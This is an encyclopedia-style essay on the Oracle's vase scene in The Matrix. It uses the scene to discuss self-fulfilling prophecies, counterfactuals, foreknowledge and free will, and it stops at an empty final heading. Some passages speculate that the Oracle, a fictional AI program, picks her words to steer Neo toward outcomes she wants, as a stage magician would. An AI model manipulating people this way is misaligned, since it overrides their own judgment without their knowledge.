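# The Oracle's vase in The Matrix: would Neo have broken it without the warning?

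## The scene and the question the Oracle asks

The Oracle's vase is a prop in *The Matrix*, the 1999 science-fiction film by Lana and Lilly Wachowski. The Oracle, a prophet, tells the film's hero, Neo, not to worry about the vase. He turns to look for it, knocks it over and breaks it. She then asks him whether he would have broken it if she had said nothing. The exchange lasts less than a minute and the plot doesn't depend on it, but philosophers and teachers have used it to show why forecasting is difficult when the audience can react. It is difficult because the forecast becomes one of the causes of what happens next.

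Discussions of the scene use three terms. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true in crucial part because someone made it, knew of it or believed it. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, for example if the Oracle had stayed silent. Foreknowledge is knowledge of a future event, though some philosophers use the word more strictly, for a belief caused by the future event itself.

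### The visit

Neo is the hacker alias of Thomas Anderson, a programmer who thinks he lives an ordinary life in 1999. In fact, machines defeated humanity long ago and now keep people in pods to draw energy from their bodies, occupying their minds with a simulated world called the Matrix. Morpheus, the captain of a rebel ship, wakes Neo from the simulation because he believes Neo is "the One", the man who will free everyone else.

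That belief comes from the Oracle. The Matrix 101, a fan guide to the films, quotes Morpheus's account, in which a man born inside the Matrix had the power to reshape it, and after he died the Oracle prophesied his return. She also told Morpheus that Morpheus would find the man. He now takes Neo, his candidate, back into the simulation to see her. Neo is sceptical, and earlier in the film he tells Morpheus that he does not believe in fate because he dislikes the idea of not being in control of his life.

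Outside the Oracle's apartment, Neo asks Morpheus whether she knows everything. Morpheus replies that she would say she knows enough. Neo says, half asking, that she's never wrong. Morpheus advises him not to think in terms of right and wrong, telling him "She is a guide". This is an odd way for her most devoted follower to describe a prophet, and it suggests he values her for something other than accuracy.

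The waiting room is full of other candidates, most of them children, one of whom bends spoons by thought. Then a woman shows Neo into the kitchen, where the Oracle, an elderly woman in ordinary clothes, is baking cookies. Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, a transcript with stage directions, records what follows. The Oracle tells Neo that she would offer him a seat, but he isn't going to take it. She adds that he shouldn't worry about the vase. "What vase?" he asks. As he turns to look for one, he knocks a vase of flowers to the floor, where it shatters.

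"That vase," she says. Neo apologises. She repeats that he needn't worry, since one of her kids can fix it. He asks how she knew, but she doesn't tell him. She says the question that will really "bake your noodle" (puzzle him) later on is "would you still have broken it if I hadn't said anything". Then she remarks that he is cuter than she expected, and the conversation moves to other things. Neo never answers, and nobody in the film returns to the question.

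Neo asks only how the Oracle knew he would break the vase. She sets aside that question about the source of her knowledge and asks about the effect of her words: would he still have broken it if she hadn't said anything? Her question is easy to misremember as Neo's because he is the one it is supposed to trouble.

Written versions of the scene differ on whether Neo turns to look before he breaks the vase. Rennick (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, quotes a text, listed in her references as a 1996 script, in which he simply knocks a vase to the floor. In the Scraps from the Loft transcript and Shmoop's study guide *The Matrix Fate and Free Will Quotes*, he turns to look first. The spoken lines are the same, but the turn matters because it is the only visible link between the Oracle's remark and the breakage. Without it, a reader might think Neo was merely clumsy.

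### Her words, their effect and her question

Taken strictly, the Oracle's remark about the vase is an instruction rather than a prediction, so it can't be true or false. It presupposes that there is a vase and that Neo might have reason to worry about it. She doesn't say that it will break, when it will break, or that he will break it. She could have used the same words if the vase were already cracked or if she were about to throw it out. Her remark about the chair, however, is a prediction. She says flatly that Neo won't sit down, and he could have proved her wrong by sitting.

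The Oracle's "That vase" makes it fairly plain that she saw the accident coming, and she doesn't deny it when Neo asks how she knew. But viewers tend to merge what she expects with what she says. She expects Neo to break the vase but keeps this to herself, and her earlier remark hints at it without disclosing it. Neo connects the two only after the vase breaks.

The Oracle's remark also draws Neo's attention to the vase, even though she tells him to leave it out of his thoughts. Within a second he is looking for it. Because she says "the" vase, he gathers that she has a particular one in mind, and because he hasn't noticed any, he looks around out of curiosity. He doesn't believe before the crash that he is going to break something, so he can't be trying to cause the accident or avoid it.

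In MITH's *Matrix and Baudrillard* (2008), an online discussion for a course at the University of Maryland, one student observed that Neo could have said "What vase?" without turning round. The student concluded that the Oracle must have foreseen his reaction, or her comment would have achieved nothing, but added that this assumes she wanted the vase broken, when she may only have been amusing herself. The Matrix 101 treats the moment as the first concrete case of her steering Neo. It says she "planted something in his mind" and got the result that she had predicted or wanted. The guide leaves open whether she was testing how suggestible he is or showing off her powers, and nothing on screen settles that. Predicting the result is different from wanting it, though, because if she wanted the vase broken and knew which words would make Neo break it, she needed very little ability to see the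 future.

The Oracle then asks whether Neo would still have broken the vase if she had said nothing. In this counterfactual, Neo stands in the same spot in the same kitchen, beside the same flowers, and only her remark is missing. Her word "still" allows for a yes. Both answers fit everything the audience sees, because the film shows only the version in which she speaks.

The Oracle asks whether Neo would have broken the vase if she had said nothing. Many viewers go on to ask whether he has free will, which is a reasonable but separate question. Shmoop's guide puts the exchange first in its list of quotations on fate and free will, and extends the doubt to the Oracle herself, on the ground that she was always going to say what she said. The questions are separate because a man with free will might have backed into the vase without a warning, and a man whose every movement was fixed in advance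 might have missed it.

### What she is, and how her other predictions turn out

The first film doesn't explain how the Oracle foresees events. The sequels, *The Matrix Reloaded* and *The Matrix Revolutions* (both 2003), reveal that she is a computer program the machines created to study the human psyche. What she learned helped them build a simulation that most people would accept. She is therefore an artificial intelligence predicting the behavior of a human, Neo.

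The sequels also suggest that she works by understanding people, not by seeing the future. In *Reloaded* she tells Neo that nobody can see past a choice they don't understand. At the end of *Revolutions*, when another program asks whether she knew how things would turn out, she says she didn't know but believed. If that is how she works, she may well have foreknowledge in the everyday sense, but not in the strict sense, since the future breakage doesn't help cause her belief about it. The kitchen scene already contains a small sign that her knowledge has limits, when she finds Neo cuter than she had thought. One of the Maryland students took this as evidence that she isn't all-knowing. Another replied that knowing some events in advance is different from knowing them all, which seems right and agrees with Morpheus's remark that she knows enough.

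Two other predictions from the same conversation bear on the vase. One concerns whether Neo is the One. The Oracle gives him a mock medical examination and tells him that he already knows what she is going to say. "I'm not The One," he says. She says she is sorry, and that he has the gift but seems to be waiting for something, perhaps his next life. As The Matrix 101 points out, it is Neo who says he isn't the One, and the Oracle lets him think so. Yet he later tells his crewmate Trinity that the Oracle said it, and many viewers hear it the same way. *Entry on: The Matrix* (Shalet, 2022), a peer-reviewed survey article on the film's use of myth, lists it among the things the Oracle tells him. With the vase, too, the Oracle made no outright claim, and Neo supplied the rest.

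Neo turns out to be the One after all. Late in the film, Agent Smith, a program that polices the Matrix, shoots him dead. Trinity, standing over his body on the ship, says he can't be dead, because the Oracle told her she would fall in love with the One and she loves him. Neo revives, now able to do as he likes with the simulation, so the Oracle's offhand remark about a next life turns out to be accurate.

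Her other prediction is much more explicit. She says Morpheus believes in Neo so blindly that he will give up his life to save him. One of the two will die, and Neo will have to choose which. Most of this happens soon afterwards. A member of the crew betrays them, and Morpheus throws himself at Smith so that Neo can get away. The agents capture Morpheus and start trying to extract the codes that would let them destroy Zion, the last human city. His crew decide to kill him by unplugging his body before he gives up the codes.

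Neo stops them, saying this can't be coincidence because the Oracle told him that it would happen and that he would have to choose. He goes back into the Matrix with Trinity and gets Morpheus out. Unlike in the kitchen, he knows what the prediction is and acts with it in mind.

Shalet counts the Oracle's prediction that Neo or Morpheus would die as fulfilled, because Neo chose to save Morpheus at the cost of his own life and Smith then kills him. One could object that both men are alive when the film ends. In any case, the Oracle had hedged by leaving Neo to choose which of them would die. Morpheus shows no interest in whether she was right. Just after the rescue, when Neo begins to repeat what she said about him, Morpheus interrupts to say that she told him "exactly what you needed to hear".

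The Maryland student who noticed that Neo didn't have to turn round saw the vase as a small version of this larger story. The student asked, much as the Oracle does, whether Neo would have become the One if she had never mentioned Morpheus's death, and thought he would not. There is more evidence for this than for the vase, since Neo says that her words are on his mind when he decides to act.

### The scene in teaching and in print

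Philosophy teachers have regularly used *The Matrix* almost since its release. Eng writes in a chapter on the film that, from a traditional Western philosophical perspective, it "practically teaches itself", and lists free will and determinism among the problems in its story. William Irwin edited two popular essay collections, *The Matrix and Philosophy* and *More Matrix and Philosophy*. Johnson (2018) includes both on the reading list for *The Matrix Saga*, a lesson in an online course on philosophy through science fiction. The lesson discusses foreknowledge using a piece of candy that the Oracle offers Neo in *Reloaded*. Teachers have also used the film in schools. Shalet reports using it with students of sixteen and seventeen, though to teach Plato's cave and the relation of mind to body rather than the vase.

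The Oracle's exact words also appear outside philosophy, as the title of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, which is now mainly about AI.

The Maryland students disagreed in 2008 over what to call the scene. One, in a longer comment about predetermination, described it as a hint of the Oracle's foreknowledge. The student who had pressed the point about turning round answered that "self-fulfilling prophecy" was the better term for much of this, and that the Oracle uses both with the vase, since she foresees how Neo will respond to a remark and the remark then causes the accident. In 2021 Rennick quoted the scene in a philosophy journal article on self-fulfilling prophecies, as a vivid picture of foreknowledge influencing present action.

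## Does the warning count as a self-fulfilling prophecy?

The Maryland student who preferred the label "self-fulfilling prophecy" was using a sociologist's term. Merton explained it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an invented story about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but one Wednesday a false rumor spreads that it can't pay its depositors. People line up to withdraw their money, the lines frighten more people into joining them, and the bank fails, which makes the rumor true.

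Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as beginning with "a false definition of the situation", or a mistaken idea of what is going on, which leads to new behavior that makes the idea true. For example, a student who is convinced she will fail an exam spends more time worrying than studying, and does badly. Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they thought of them as strikebreakers. Many of those workers had few other jobs open to them, so they then took strikebreaking work.

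The vase doesn't fit this definition well, because nobody in the kitchen starts with a false belief that later comes true. Neo has no belief about breaking a vase. The Oracle seems to expect the accident, and she is right. The timing also differs, because the rumor was about the state of the bank that Wednesday, and an accountant could have checked the books and found it false. The Oracle's expectation is about something that hasn't happened yet, so it can't be checked that way.

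In a handbook chapter on self-fulfilling prophecies, Biggs (2011) describes a similar difficulty. When an unruly crowd fights back after the police attack it, it is hard to say whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand. Biggs finds it easier to ask whether the crowd would have gone home quietly if the police had held back. He therefore requires only that the belief be "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have produced a different result. Under this definition, the Oracle's warning can count as a self-fulfilling prophecy even if she was right from the start, but only if Neo would not have broken the vase had she expected something else.

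### Four conditions

Rennick defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one where knowledge or awareness of the future is "a crucial factor" in events turning out as foretold. This definition doesn't require a false belief. In her simplest example, one person tells another "I know you will wear purple tomorrow", and the other wears purple because of it.

Most definitions of a self-fulfilling prophecy combine some or all of four conditions: someone makes a prediction, it comes true, it would not have come true (or would have been less likely to) if nobody had made it, and it has this effect because somebody believes it.

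The vase breaks, so if the Oracle makes a prediction, it comes true. It is less clear that she makes one, since she expects the accident but only hints at it. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, treats a prediction as a claim that people can express in many ways besides stating it. A school that puts a new child in the reading group for weak readers expresses the prediction that the child will read badly, at least to anyone who knows what the group is for. By that standard, the Oracle expresses a prediction only to someone who knows why she mentions the vase, such as a viewer seeing the film for the second time, and not to Neo.

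The condition that the event would not have happened without the prediction excludes ordinary correct forecasts. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow comes true, and everyone who hears it believes it, but the sun would have risen anyway. Merton makes the same point with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict.

King and Mertens (2023) reject this condition in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*. They describe a teacher who expects a student to do well and so sets harder work, which leads the student to succeed. Even if the student would have found some other motivation and succeeded without the harder work, they call the prediction self-fulfilling because it did bring about the success, just as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started another. They exclude only predictions that played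 no part in producing the result. For example, if a teacher's high hopes would have made her mark generously, but the student's work earns top marks without any generosity, her hopes played no part in the result.

On their view, the Oracle's remark is self-fulfilling if it made Neo turn and break the vase, even if the answer to her question is yes and he would have broken it anyway. Kopec disagrees, because a prediction that would have come true anyway hasn't fulfilled itself in the traditional sense. Kopec's usage is closer to Merton's, since the bank in Merton's story would have survived for years without the rumor. It also suits the scene better, because it makes the answer to the Oracle's question relevant to whether her remark was self-fulfilling.

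Kopec does relax the condition in another way, by requiring only that the announcement change the probability of the outcome. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten tosses go to Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Then an analyst says on television that Jones will win, and eighteen people who hadn't planned to vote turn out for Jones. Jones now leads by nine and loses only if all ten tosses go to Smith, so Jones's chance of winning is 1,023 in 1,024. It would be strange to deny that the broadcast contributed to the result, even though it didn't guarantee it.

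This probabilistic version is more useful for the vase. If the Oracle had said nothing, Neo might still have knocked it over, or he might have turned round without touching it. Her remark meets the condition if it made the accident more likely, and that depends on facts about Neo and the kitchen, not on the definition.

### Belief and distraction

Oedipus is the standard example of a prophecy that works through belief. He learns of a prophecy that he will kill his father and marry his mother. He thinks the couple who raised him are his parents, so he leaves home to avoid harming them. On his travels he kills a stranger, his real father, and marries the widow, his mother. As Rennick notes, he leaves because he thinks the prophecy will come true unless he acts to prevent it, so he doesn't consider it infallible.

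A definition that left out belief would include some odd cases. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) imagines a scientist who publishes a prediction of how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some future period. Without the publication, the number would have fallen short, but newspaper editors think their readers will find the prediction interesting, and their reports about it make up the difference. The editors needn't believe the prediction or even understand it. To exclude such cases, Harel requires that people believe the prediction and that their belief explain what they do.

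Neo is more like the editors than like Oedipus. He doesn't yet know there is a prediction to believe, and the Oracle's remark works by distracting him.

Changing the message shows how Oedipus's case differs from Neo's. If Oedipus had heard that he would live to a great age, he would have had no reason to leave home. If the Oracle had told Neo not to worry about the cat, he might well have turned round anyway, with the vase still beside him. Medical researchers use a related method to find out how much of a painkiller's effect comes from belief. Biggs describes a design in which they give the drug to one group of patients openly and to another secretly, through a drip already in place. Any extra relief in the first group comes from knowing about the treatment. Dropping a pan behind Neo without saying anything would be a similar test. If he spun round and broke the vase, he would have done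 it without any belief about the vase.

If the Oracle had told Neo plainly that he was about to knock over the flowers next to him, and he had believed her, he would probably have kept still and the vase might have survived. Her words would have been a self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that helps to prevent what it predicts. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy". The Oracle's actual remark can cause the accident partly because Neo doesn't understand it.

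This makes the scene an awkward example for Rennick, who writes that her cases share "awareness of (and belief in)" the content of the prophecy. She adds that in all her examples up to that point, including the vase, the person the prophecy is about learns of it, or thinks they have, and believes it to some extent. Neo does neither before the vase breaks. The script she quotes leaves out the moment when he turns, which may be why the mismatch is easy to miss.

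Rennick stretches the role of belief furthest in an example she invented. Julia looks into a crystal ball and sees her assistant, Sue, stuck in a cellar. Julia doesn't believe it but writes it in her diary. Sue, who isn't wearing her glasses, misreads the entry as saying that her twin sister Prue will be trapped. She hurries down to save Prue, forgets the keys and locks herself in. Nobody believes the true prophecy, but Sue acts on a belief about the future. The only relevant belief Neo gets from the Oracle's remark is that there is a vase nearby, which is a true belief about the present. If that counted as belief in a prophecy, so would the belief produced by almost any remark that makes somebody look round.

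### Whether the Oracle's own belief is enough

The Oracle's beliefs might make the warning a self-fulfilling prophecy even if Neo's don't. Rennick allows that the person who believes a prophecy can be different from the person it is about. Her example is the animated film *Kung Fu Panda*, in which Grand Master Oogway has a vision that the villain, Tai Lung, will escape from prison. Master Shifu, hoping to prevent this, sends a bird to the prison with orders to tighten security, and Tai Lung picks his lock with one of the bird's feathers. Tai Lung never hears the prophecy, but it comes true because Shifu believed it.

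A well-known experiment in an American elementary school has the same structure. As King and Mertens recount, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the children an intelligence test in 1960s classrooms under the pretence that it could identify pupils about to "bloom". They then named about a fifth of the children to their teachers as likely bloomers, having in fact picked them at random. Eight months later those children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. The predictions were about the children, but the teachers were the ones who believed them. (King and Mertens also cite a later review that warns against overstating the size of such effects.)

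The Oracle might play the same role as Shifu or the teachers. Biggs describes a self-fulfilling prophecy as a sequence in which one party believes something about another, acts on the belief, and so makes it true. The kitchen scene fits this description, since the Oracle believes that Neo will break the vase, so she mentions it, and he breaks it. The film doesn't show that she speaks because of this belief, but it is hard to see why else she would mention the vase.

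One problem is that Biggs also requires at least some of the people involved to misread what happened and think the belief merely reflected how things already were. Neo arguably does this when he asks how she knew. But in Biggs's main examples, people fail to see what their own beliefs have done, as when depositors don't realize that their panic is sinking the bank. The Oracle's question shows that she understands what her remark may have done. She also differs from the prophets Merton complained about, who cite the outcome as proof that they were right all along, because she gives Neo a reason to doubt that proof.

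The more serious problem is that the Oracle's belief comes too early in the chain of causes. Shifu and the teachers receive a prediction, believe it, and then act, so the prediction affects the outcome through their belief. The Oracle's belief comes before her remark and explains at most why she makes it. Between the remark and the crash, no one else comes to believe the prediction, and her own belief has no further effect. If her kind of belief were enough, a practical joke would count as a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as when a boy puts a frog in his sister's bed because he expects her to scream. He is right about the scream and helps to cause it, but he does so by carrying out a plan.

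King and Mertens might be more willing to count the warning, since they allow the same person to make a prediction and use it. But they also say that people involved in typical cases don't intend the outcome, and the film leaves open whether the Oracle intended Neo to break the vase.

### Four cases compared

Two other stories help to classify the vase case. In the first, which Rennick takes from W. Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* (1933), a man in Baghdad meets Death, who makes what looks like a threatening gesture, and the man flees to Samarra. Death later explains that the gesture was a start of surprise at seeing him in Baghdad, because they had an appointment that night in Samarra. In the second, from "The Fortuneteller", an episode of the animated series *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, the fortune-teller Aunt Wu tells an old man that he will be wearing red shoes on the day he meets his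 true love, so he wears them every day.

| Case | Does someone make a prediction? | Does it come true? | Was it less likely otherwise? | Does it work through belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedipus | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, his own |
| Samarra | Only as the man reads the gesture | Yes, by implication | Probably, if he had no other reason to go | Yes, though he misreads the gesture |
| Red shoes | Yes | Yes, whenever he meets her | Yes | Yes, his own |
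| The vase | She hints at it | Yes | Unsettled | Not Neo's, and the Oracle's only explains why she speaks |

The red shoes are the clearest case. Wu needs no supernatural insight, because the old man only has to believe her. His shoes have no influence on what she told him, so there is no causal loop, in which later events help to cause earlier ones. Her prediction ensures he'll have the right shoes on if he finds his true love, but it doesn't help him do so.

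Like Neo, the man who flees to Samarra has received no clear prediction and reacts to a sign he doesn't understand. But the man runs because he thinks Death is after him, while Neo has no comparable thought about the vase and is merely curious.

The Oracle's warning therefore counts as a self-fulfilling prophecy under a broad causal definition, provided that it made the accident more likely. It doesn't meet a strict belief-based definition such as Harel's, which requires people to believe the prediction and act on that belief. Rennick's definition also covers the warning if it made the accident more likely, because the definition mentions awareness of the future without saying whose. However, her account of what the cases have in common is too narrow to include it.

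## Would Neo still have broken the vase?

Deciding whether the remark made the accident more likely requires answering the Oracle's own question. Nobody can rerun the scene without her line, and imagining her silence requires a rule about what else to change and what to keep the same.

The best-known rule comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a counterfactual concerns the nearest possible worlds, the complete ways things could have gone that most resemble what actually happened. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis describes a simple version for suppositions about a particular time. We keep the past as it was until shortly before that time, make the smallest change that lets the supposition come true, and let events unfold from there according to the laws of nature. The counterfactual is true if its second half holds in every world that results. Lewis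 thought this version too rigid to cover every case, but adequate for most everyday ones.

A short sequence of events has to lead up to the change. Lewis points out that if someone had struck a match lying a foot from the box, the match would have needed time to cross the gap. In the kitchen, the Oracle might open her mouth to speak and then decide not to. Neo is then standing beside the flowers with no reason to look for a vase. He doesn't turn, and the vase is still intact at the moment when it actually broke. The film favors this answer, since it shows him turning because of what she said.

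But the Oracle asks whether Neo would have broken the vase at all, not just at that moment. Without the warning, he would still have had to turn round to leave the kitchen, and he could have knocked it over then. We can't rule this out from the film, because the vase is already broken by the time he leaves. If he hits it in some of the nearest possible worlds and misses it in others, then neither "he would have broken it" nor "he wouldn't have broken it" is true. Pruss (2007) gives another example in *Prophecy Without Middle Knowledge*, where it is false that the moon would be Brie if it were made of French cheese, and also false that it wouldn't be.

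The most defensible answer is therefore that Neo wouldn't have broken the vase when he did, but might have broken it later. This meets Kopec's condition that the words raise the probability of the outcome.

### Reasoning backwards from her silence

One could also argue that the Oracle mentions the vase because she expects Neo to break it. On this view, if she had said nothing, it would have to be because she didn't foresee him breaking it, so the vase would have been safe.

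Lewis calls this a back-tracking argument, because it alters the past to account for a change in the present. In an example he borrows, Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is normally generous, would help him.

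Lewis doesn't think this reasoning is simply wrong, because counterfactuals are vague and listeners tend to adopt whatever reading gives a speaker a chance of being right. But when people are asked whether Jim's pride is depriving him of Jack's help, they go back to saying that it isn't, because Jack would refuse anyway. They are again assuming that the quarrel happened, and imagining that Jim somehow overcame his pride. Lewis sets backtracking aside because only the ordinary reading gives a clear contrast between a past that stays fixed and a future that depends on the present.

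Another reason to set the backtracking argument aside here is that the Oracle is asking what her words did, and the argument makes them irrelevant. On that argument, the vase survives only because it was never going to fall. The argument also depends on a guess about why she would have kept quiet. She might have done so because she saw that Neo would break the vase without her help, in which case he would still have broken it.

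Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that when Lewis's analysis is applied to physically irreversible processes, it often fails to explain why the past stays fixed and the future doesn't. A shattering vase is one such process. This is a problem for Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, but it isn't a reason to change the Oracle's past when asking what her remark caused. Her ability to see the future would be a better reason, since Lewis himself lists precognition among the cases where the rule that the past stays fixed may not hold.

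### If she sees the future

Suppose the Oracle has foreknowledge in the strict sense that Gallow adopts in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, so that the vase's breaking causes her belief that it will break. If we hold the past fixed and imagine that she keeps quiet, she still has the belief, but Neo doesn't turn and the vase doesn't break. This result is strange because her belief is false and the event that was supposed to cause it never happens.

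Gallow deals with a similar problem using two Christmas presents. Santa has packed a toy in a girl's present and coal in her sister's, but neither child knows which is which. The girl has a sticker to put on either present. An oracle with news from the future tells her that the present with the sticker contains the toy, so she puts it on her own and gets the toy. Suppose she had put it on her sister's instead. If the oracle's words stay fixed, Santa must have given the toy to the sister, which would mean that the girl's choice of where to put the sticker affected what he had packed earlier. To avoid this, Gallow imagines that the girl's choice doesn't depend on anything that came before it, and then works out what else would change. The toy stays where it was, so the oracle's announcement would have been different.

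The same method applies to the vase. If a cough stops the Oracle from speaking, Neo doesn't turn and the vase doesn't break. Her vision is an effect of what happens, so it would have shown the vase intact. The backtracking argument also concluded that she foresaw no breakage, but it used that to explain her silence. Here the cough explains her silence, which keeps the vase intact and so changes what she foresaw.

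The future the Oracle sees includes her warning, so she can't learn from it whether Neo would have broken the vase without the warning. Pruss makes a closely related point about the Gospel story in which Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him three times before the cock crows. Pruss argues that to decide whether to say this, God must know what Peter would do if told, not merely what Peter will do. Similarly, a person deciding whether to take an aspirin needs to know whether their headache would go away with the aspirin and whether it would go away without it. Knowing only that the headache will go away doesn't help them decide.

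Pruss thinks that a seer could sometimes get round this by assuming that people act the same way in situations they can't tell apart. A man who drinks coffee at his mortal enemy's house would also have drunk it if it had contained a poison he couldn't taste. But the Oracle can't use that assumption to work out what Neo would have done if she had said nothing, because he can hear whether she speaks.

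If the vision prompts her to speak, there is also a causal loop. The breakage causes the vision, the vision causes the remark, the remark makes Neo turn, and his turning breaks the vase. Rennick compares such loops with the Book of Life, a thought experiment by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman imagines finding a library book that has his name as its title and describes his childhood accurately. He looks up the present minute, 3:03, and reads that he is reading the book. Then he turns to 3:28 and reads that he is leaving for the university president's office, which reminds him of an appointment he had forgotten. The entry for 3:22 records that the entry for 3:28 has just reminded him of it.

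Goldman wanted to show that people's voluntary actions can be predictable. Rennick uses the story for a different purpose. The book's reader leaves at 3:28 because he read that he would. If the book's author somehow witnessed him leaving, the book has that entry because he left, which makes a loop. If the author learned the details another way, the book still reminds the reader of his appointment, but there is no loop.

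Many people object that although each event in a loop has a cause, nothing seems to explain why the loop as a whole happened or where its information came from. Rennick reports three replies. Lewis accepts that there is no answer and says that people already live with other inexplicable things, such as the decay of a tritium atom. Hanley thinks the question is badly put, because the information has no first source and comes from itself, by ordinary causes. Levin says that the origin of any atom is equally mysterious, since its history either goes back forever or just starts. A loop only looks more mysterious because we can see all of it at once.

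Levin's reply is the most persuasive of the three, but it leaves a puzzle. The Oracle could foresee a broken vase, mention it and so cause the breakage, or she could foresee nothing, say nothing and leave the vase intact. Both histories are consistent, and nothing in the loop explains why the first happened and not the second. The loop is otherwise modest, since much of what drives it comes from outside, including Neo's curiosity and where someone left the flowers. It also doesn't need the run of coincidences that Rennick finds in stories about people trying to escape a prophecy, because Neo isn't trying to escape one.

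### If she calculates

The sequels suggest that the Oracle may instead work from what she knows about the present and the past. Johnson, in *In Defense of The Matrix Saga*, suggests that she mostly remembers. In *Reloaded*, the Architect, who designed the Matrix, tells Neo that five others were the One before him, and that the machines destroyed Zion and started again each time. Johnson infers that the same events recur in each cycle, and that the Oracle has already seen a visitor break the vase five times. The film doesn't confirm this, and the cycles would have to be remarkably alike for six men to knock over the same vase.

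Even if Johnson is right, the Oracle's memory has the same weakness as a vision. If she warned all five of Neo's predecessors, she has only seen what happens after a warning. To know from memory what happens without one, she would need to have kept quiet at least once.

Johnson adds that she must calculate too, since she accurately predicts events after Neo refuses to cooperate with the machines, which none of the others did. Calculation is much better suited to her question. From Neo's position, his habits and the words she is about to say, she works out that he will turn and hit the vase. Then she repeats the calculation without the words. Her belief comes from facts about the kitchen before the accident, so there is no loop. On this account, she may already know the answer when she asks Neo the question.

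Such a calculator might be wrong if it had to reveal its predictions. Ismael (2019) discusses this puzzle in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. In 1814 the French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and every particle's position and motion, and could therefore predict everything in a deterministic universe. Suppose this intelligence is connected to a box that flashes red if it receives the prediction that it will flash green, and green if it receives the prediction that it will flash red. Anyone could build this box, and it obeys the laws of physics. Yet if the intelligence has to reveal its prediction to the box, the prediction will be wrong. More information and computing power don't help, because the box always acts after it receives the prediction.

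Ismael answers that determinism never guaranteed such a predictor. The laws fix what happens next only given the total state of the universe, and a predictor inside the universe can't establish that it knows the total state. However many facts it collects, there could be one more object whose pull changes the result. In relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some influences on a future event can't have reached the predictor yet.

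Unlike the box, Neo doesn't know what the Oracle expects. She works out what he will do and then says something that doesn't reveal it. A plain warning would have put him in the box's position, and she might not have been able to announce any breakage that would then happen.

If the Oracle can calculate the effects of different remarks, she can choose the one that gets the result she wants. She can do this by guessing how people will react, as a stage magician does, without foreknowledge. Johnson's reading of the sequels gives this idea some support, since he argues that the prophecy of the One was itself a trick to bring each candidate to the machines. If she was steering Neo, she presumably thought the vase would survive without her remark, though she could have been wrong.

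### Whether Neo was free

Many viewers take the scene as evidence that Neo has no free will. The traditional argument for such a conclusion is about God. The University of Notre Dame's lecture slides *Free Will vs. Fate & Foreknowledge* set out a version from the eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards:

1. We have no choice about past events.
2. In the past, God knew what we would do in the future.
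3. So we have no choice about God's having known that we would do a particular thing.
4. If we have no choice about one fact, and no choice about its connection to another, we have no choice about the other.
5. We have no choice about the fact that if God knows we will do something, we will do it.
6. So we have no choice about what we will do.

A natural reply is that knowing about an act doesn't cause it. A person who watches through a window as someone sits down knows that they are sitting down but doesn't make them sit. This is true, but it doesn't refute the argument. As the slides point out, a reply has to show which premise is false, and none of the premises involves God causing anything. One could instead reject premise 2. Thomas Aquinas, for example, held that God is outside time, in which case God's knowledge isn't in the past and the premise is false.

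The argument is weaker with the Oracle in place of God. It needs a predictor who can't be wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* states the problem in terms of a being who knows the future infallibly. If the Oracle calculates, the fact about the past is only that she believed Neo would break the vase. Neo has no choice about her having believed it, but her belief could have turned out false, so nothing like premise 5 connects it to what he does. If she sees the future in the strict sense, premise 1 looks doubtful, because she held her past belief as a result of what Neo later does. Rennick similarly says that Goldman didn't have to leave the library, although his leaving made the book's entry true.

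Theodore Schick's essay "Fate, Freedom, and Foreknowledge" discusses these subjects in the first film. Salon's review of *The Matrix and Philosophy*, the collection that includes it, credits Schick with untangling the film's treatment of fate and free will, which the reviewer found more sophisticated than it seems. Johnson concentrates on the sequels and thinks the world of the films is largely deterministic, with only occasional real choices. For him, the best candidate for a free act is Neo's surrender to Agent Smith at the end of *Revolutions*, which nobody predicted and none of Neo's predecessors had done. Johnson is unsure even about this, because if Neo would make the same choice every time, it is hard to say that he could have done otherwise.

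Johnson goes too far with another example, Neo's choice to sit down beside the Oracle on a park bench in *Reloaded*. Johnson suggests that even if nothing determined the choice, Neo couldn't have done otherwise, since all five predecessors sat. But their choices are only evidence about what Neo will do, and Neo refused to cooperate with the machines even though all five had cooperated.

The vase is a poor test of free will because Neo breaks it by accident. He never decides to break it, so there is no decision that the Oracle's foreknowledge could make unfree. At most he chooses to turn round, and even that is closer to a reflex. The bench scene is a better test, because there the Oracle offers Neo a piece of candy, which he can choose to accept or refuse. He asks whether she already knows if he will take it, and she replies that she "Wouldn't be much of an oracle" if she didn't. "But if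 you already know, how can I make a choice?" he asks. Johnson traces this problem back to the philosopher Boethius.

With the candy, Neo has two options and time to think about them, which he never had with the vase. The Oracle answers his question by saying that he has already made the choice and has come to understand why he made it. Wartenberg, in a review of *The Matrix Reloaded*, compares this idea to Spinoza's view that freedom lies in accepting what has to happen, and complains that the film puts its philosophy into speeches when it could have shown it. But the candy does show something, because the Oracle tells Neo that she knows what he will do without telling him whether he will take it. If she had said that he would, he could have refused just to prove her wrong.

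## How can a forecaster be right when its words change the outcome?

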